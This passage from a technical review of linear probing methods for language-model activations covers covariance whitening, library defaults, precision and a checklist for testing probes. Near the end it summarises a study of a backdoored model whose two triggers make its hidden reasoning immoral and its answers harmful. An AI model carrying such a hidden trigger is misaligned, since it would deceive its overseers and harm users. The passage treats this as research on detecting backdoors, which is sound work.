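Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used this measure to study why fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. After such fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B fulfilled rose from 13% to 25%. At every layer, they computed a safety direction (the mean difference between refusing and complying) and a reasoning direction (the mean difference between correct and incorrect solutions). The whitened cosine between the two directions was positive in the first few layers and then negative, reaching −0.75 near the end of the 7B model and −0.23 in the 3B model. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes activations away from safe behaviour.

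The covariance came from the last token of 600 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The two models have 3,584 and 2,048 dimensions, so at least 2,985 and 1,449 directions have an estimated variance of zero. To make the matrix invertible, the researchers added a ridge term:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{reg}}=\Sigma+0.001\,I$$

This small term can strongly affect the result. A direction with a variance of 1 gets a weight of about 1 in the cosine, while a direction in which the 600 prompts don't vary at all gets a weight of 1,000. If 1% of the squared length of both vectors lies in such directions, that 1% becomes about 91% of each vector's whitened squared length. The ridge is the same at every layer, although activations grow in the last layers, so part of the trend across layers could come from the correction. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes used a ridge close to the average variance per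 dimension, so repeating the calculation with that value would be a useful check.

The cosine also depends on the prompts used to compute the covariance. Half of them are harmful, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts adds to the variance and counts for less in the cosine. The prompts also don't include the worked solutions that define the reasoning direction, and a covariance computed from those solutions could give a different cosine for the same two directions.

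More fundamentally, the sign of the plain dot product, not the whitened cosine, determines whether moving along one direction moves activations backwards along the other. With the standard deviations above, $a=(3,1,0)$ and $b=(3,-1,0)$ have a whitened cosine of −0.83 but a plain cosine of 0.80, so a step along $a$ is also a step forward along $b$. Zhu and colleagues used the plain dot product to measure movement during fine-tuning. In the layers they first selected, the movement was consistently away from safety in the 7B model. In the 3B model it had mixed signs and averaged almost zero, even though the whitened cosine was negative in all of those layers.

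Their stronger evidence comes from penalizing movement along the safety direction during fine-tuning. Applying the penalty in five layers of the 7B model reduced the rate of harmful answers to 11%. In the 3B model, they had to extend it from seven layers to 14 before the rate returned to its original 10%. These results support the safety direction without depending on the whitened cosine.

### The causal inner product

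Choosing a formula for the cosine means deciding which representations to treat as equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses this choice to distinguish versions of the hypothesis that concepts are directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) bases its formula on the model's output instead of a set of prompts.

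A language model scores each possible next token $y$ after a text $x$ by the dot product $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation vector and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's output vector. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$\big(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\big)^\top\big(A\,\gamma(y)\big)=\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$$

One could therefore transform both sets of vectors without changing any prediction, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. But the transformation changes the angles between output vectors, so the model's behaviour alone doesn't determine the plain cosine between two concepts.

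Park and colleagues settle the choice by requiring that causally separable concepts be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, such as the gender of a word and its language. In practice they use

$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b$$

where the covariance is taken over the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. The formula has the same form as the whitened cosine's numerator, with the vocabulary as the reference data. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so there is enough data to invert the matrix without a ridge. The same inner product also links the two uses of a concept direction, since multiplying a direction between output vectors by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives the matching direction for steering the final activation vector.

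If the assumption about separable concepts holds, this version supports conclusions about how concepts affect the next token. It applies to the last layer, so using it on a probe in the middle of the network also requires assuming that later blocks preserve the geometry.

A cosine near zero is also weak evidence that two concepts are separable. Two random directions in 4,096 whitened dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.016, so almost any unrelated pair looks perpendicular. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports this problem with the experiments of Park and colleagues and a follow-up paper, saying that the perpendicular directions they found appear practically everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict them.

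## Software defaults, numerical precision and a procedure for checking a probe

Two researchers can follow the same published method but train probes on different vectors because their software has different defaults. Most people who train probes use Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, or TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations. These libraries differ in how they treat the BOS token, the last layer and numerical precision.

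### BOS tokens

According to the reference page for *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, TransformerLens puts a BOS token before any text by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. Researchers should switch this off when they pass in only part of a prompt. An unexpected BOS token shifts every position by one, so a probe meant to read the fifth token would read the fourth.

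The setting has no effect when TransformerLens generates text, because the library then follows the tokenizer's own format. If the tokenizer doesn't add BOS, the model can generate an answer without it, and the researcher may then prepend BOS when reading the activations for that same answer.

BOS matters most for very short inputs, such as a single word. In a comparison on GPT-2 and Gemma models, a token's vector was much closer to its vectors in 50 ordinary texts of 1,024 tokens when BOS preceded it than when the model received the token alone. Every two-token input gave a closer match than the token alone, even a control input that ended in an unrelated token. A token in first position usually becomes a sink, so a probe trained on single words without BOS could receive almost the same vector for every word.

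### Folded and centered weights

For years, TransformerLens also changed a model's weights while loading it. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader that leaves the weights unchanged. The old loader still works, and the new one has a compatibility mode that makes the same changes. A probe trained with the old defaults may therefore receive different activations after an upgrade.

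One of these changes is folding, which moves each normalization layer's gain into the weights that follow. The residual stream stays the same, but the normalization layer's output no longer includes the gain. Qiu and colleagues described an outlier column with a gain of 0.006. After folding, that column would be about 170 times larger in the input to a probe that reads the normalized vectors.

Another change does affect the residual stream. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that the library subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream, so that each block's contribution sums to zero. Every activation vector $h$ then becomes

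$$h' = h-\bar h\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar h=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Unlike centering a dataset, this subtracts the average entry of a single vector from all of its entries. In the smallest GPT-2, the first token has a value of about 3,000 in one of 768 dimensions, which lowers all of that token's entries by about 3.9.

A model with layer normalization gives the same predictions with or without centering, because layer normalization subtracts the mean itself. RMSNorm doesn't, so centering could change the output of a Llama model. If a researcher trains a probe with weights $w$ on uncentered vectors and applies it to centered ones, each score changes by $-\bar h\sum_j w_j$, where $\bar h$ is the mean of the vector's components. Either version is fine for a probe as long as training and use match. The compatibility mode changes the weights until the researcher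 reloads the model, so switching it on halfway through an analysis mixes centered and uncentered vectors.

### The last hidden state

Hugging Face Transformers returns the hidden states as a list containing the token embeddings followed by one entry per layer. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that some models normalize the last entry before returning it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, from a check of the Llama and Qwen2 source code, that every layer entry except the last holds the raw residual stream, while the last has already gone through the final RMSNorm. A comparison across all layers of these models therefore mixes raw vectors from the earlier layers with normalized vectors from the last.

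Vector lengths can reveal whether last-layer activations have already been normalized. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), the last-layer vectors of Llama 3.1 8B all had lengths near 140, and those of Qwen2.5 7B were between about 300 and 330. RMSNorm without its gain would give every Llama vector a length of exactly 64, and the gains account for the remaining factor of about 2.2. The paper uses the near-constant lengths to justify treating all vectors as equally long. A test on vector length alone will therefore find almost nothing at this layer, even if length was informative before normalization.

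*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) measured how much the final normalization changes a probe's score. It trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In DiffuCoder, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.842, while the last layer reached 0.838 on raw vectors and 0.816 after normalization. Using the normalized score would have made the drop from the best layer look more than six times as large. In LLaDA-flash, normalization instead raised the last layer's AUROC from 0.684 to 0.698, still far below the best layer's 0.800.

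The DiffuCoder test normalized the average of the token vectors, while the LLaDA-flash test normalized each token vector and then averaged them. The order matters most when the average includes a sink, because normalizing first gives the sink's vector roughly the same length as the others.

### Numerical precision

Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library loads weights in the format named in the model's configuration file, which for most recent models is bfloat16. TransformerLens uses float32 by default. Bfloat16 and float16 use 16 bits per number, half as many as float32, so they save memory but round more coarsely. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so massive activations have the largest absolute rounding errors.

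Suppose two texts each have a sink with a value of 2,560 in some dimension. The other 49 tokens each have a value of 0.2 in the first text and −0.2 in the second. The table shows what happens if a program adds each text's values one at a time, starting with the sink, and rounds after every addition.

| Format | Gap between values from 2,048 to 4,096 | Sum for the first text | Sum for the second text |
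|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00024 | 2,569.8 | 2,550.2 |
| float16 | 2 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 2,560 | 2,560 |

In both 16-bit formats, each addition is too small to change the total, so the two texts end up with the same average. PyTorch, which both libraries are built on, usually avoids this problem because its built-in average keeps the running total in float32. But it rounds the result back to the original format, and bfloat16 values near 51 are 0.25 apart. The averages of the two texts, 51.4 and 51.0, become 51.5 and 51.0, and smaller differences between texts can disappear.

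Averaging over a long text can give the wrong result even without a sink. If 0.2 is added repeatedly in bfloat16, the total stops growing at 64, because the next possible value is 64.5 and 64.2 rounds back down to 64. After 1,000 tokens, the average would be 0.064 instead of 0.2.

The remedy is to cast the token vectors to float32 before pooling. Rathmayr and colleagues use float32 for their pooled vectors, but a cast after pooling can't recover precision already lost in the average. lmprobe, a Python library for training text probes, can store activations in float16 to save disk space, and researchers should convert these back to float32 before calculating anything. Squaring is especially risky in float16, whose largest value is 65,504. Any entry of 256 or more becomes infinite when squared, which ruins a variance or vector length unless the software uses float32 internally.

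Casting activations to float32 also can't restore precision lost while the model was running. For a massive activation of 2,557, the smallest updates from the middle blocks are around 2.6, and bfloat16 rounds them away. If a massive activation looks exactly constant from one layer to the next, rounding may be part of the reason. Checking this requires running the model in float32.

Rounding can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, because a tiny error can change which blocks the model selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests of Mixtral at half precision, the errors in next-token scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. These errors are small overall, but a token sent to a different block could have a noticeably different vector. The documentation suggests leaving the weights unprocessed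 to reduce the problem.

### Checking a probe in seven steps

The steps below start with quick checks of the data. All of them should use float32 and the exact vectors that the probe receives, except the plot of vector length, which needs a separate vector for each token.

1. Plot vector length by token position, showing both the median and the maximum over texts. This finds sink tokens. The maximum is necessary because a sink at the first period appears at a different position in each text and hardly moves the median. If some vectors are ten or more times as long as the typical one, the researcher should identify those tokens and treat any result that includes them as provisional. If all the vectors have nearly the same length, they have probably already gone through normalization.

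2. List the share of the total variance in each of the top dimensions, then repeat the calculation without the sink tokens. If a large share disappears, a few extreme cells caused it, and dropping those tokens is enough. If it remains, the data have an outlier dimension, which calls for rescaling rather than deletion. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is worth checking too, since a dominant direction can be spread over many dimensions.

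3. Train one baseline on text length alone and another on vector length alone. Both show how well a classifier can do without reading the content. If either comes close to the probe's score, that score is not evidence that the model encodes the label. lmprobe includes a text-length baseline, as well as one that trains on shuffled labels. A shuffled-label probe that scores well above chance on test data points to a leak between the training and test sets.

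4. Refit the probe with the first token left out of the average but still in the model's input, then without any of the sinks found earlier. A large fall in the score means that the probe relied on them. A rise means that they were hiding useful information. No change is harder to interpret, because the refitted probe may have replaced one source of information with another.

5. Refit the probe on raw, standardized and whitened vectors, tuning the penalty separately for each on the training data. This shows whether the result depends on the scale of the dimensions or on correlations between them. If the versions rank layers or models differently, the researcher shouldn't draw conclusions from the ranking of just one. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In *LLM Microscope* (2025), classifiers trained on hidden states from two question-answering datasets performed almost identically with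 and without standardization.

6. Test the probe on data in which the suspected confound is reversed. If deceptive answers were shorter in training, for example, the test set should contain long deceptive answers and short honest ones. A probe that relies on length will then do worse than chance, while one that ignores length will keep its score. This is the most informative check, but it only covers the confound that the researcher thought of.

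7. Report the preprocessing. The report should name the library and its version, the layer and how the list of layers is numbered, the treatment of BOS, the tokens in the average and the precision at each stage. It should also say how the researcher scaled the data and tuned the penalty, and whether the published direction is in raw or standardized coordinates. If someone else follows the report and gets a clearly different score, the original conclusion may depend on a setting that the report left out.

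*Ulterior Motives* shows how hard it can be to rule out a confound. The researcher trained a small model with two trigger tokens. The first makes the model's hidden reasoning immoral while its answers stay harmless. The second, the release trigger, makes the answers harmful if the first is also present. The probe learned to separate inputs with both triggers from inputs with only the release trigger. The test inputs had either the first trigger alone or no trigger, so detecting the release trigger couldn't help. Accuracy on these inputs was 89.4% at the first reasoning vector and fell to 58.3% at the sixth. But the first trigger separated the classes in both training and testing, so a probe that only detected traces of that token would also have passed.

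Defaults can also confound comparisons between probes. lmprobe standardizes each dimension when a probe combines several layers but does not scale a single layer unless the user asks for it. If a three-layer probe does better than a one-layer probe, the improvement may come from the standardization rather than the extra layers.

### An invented sentiment probe

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether layer 14 of a model with the same extreme values as Llama 2 7B encodes the sentiment of product reviews. The researcher has 6,000 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them positive. Positive reviews have a median length of 60 tokens and negative ones 100. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty, trained on the raw average of the activations at all the tokens, has a test AUROC of 0.88.

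The plot shows activation norms of about 20 for most tokens, 2,970 for the first token and 930 for the first period. Two dimensions hold 94% of the variance in the averaged vectors. When the researcher drops these two sink tokens, the top two dimensions hold 3%, so the problem was a few extreme values at those tokens rather than an outlier dimension. Text length alone gives an AUROC of 0.78, and the norm of the averaged vector gives 0.77. With shuffled labels, the AUROC is 0.51.

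The researcher then refits the probe in several ways and collects another 1,000 reviews with the two median lengths swapped, so that the positive reviews are longer.

| Probe | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Text length alone | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Raw, all tokens | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Raw, without the first token | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Raw, without either sink | 0.87 | 0.77 |
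| Standardized, without either sink | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Whitened with shrinkage, without either sink | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The original probe barely beats chance on the reversed test, which shows that it depended heavily on length. The ordinary test doesn't reveal this, because dropping the sinks changes the score there by no more than its standard error of about 0.01. Leaving out only the first token helps little because the period is still in the average.

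Standardizing improves both scores. Whitening does slightly better on the reversed test, but the difference is too small to be sure of with 1,000 reviews, so the researcher keeps the simpler standardized probe. Its score falls from 0.91 to 0.86 when the lengths are reversed, so it probably still relies partly on length. The researcher can conclude that the layer encodes sentiment, and should report both scores along with the 0.55 from the original probe.
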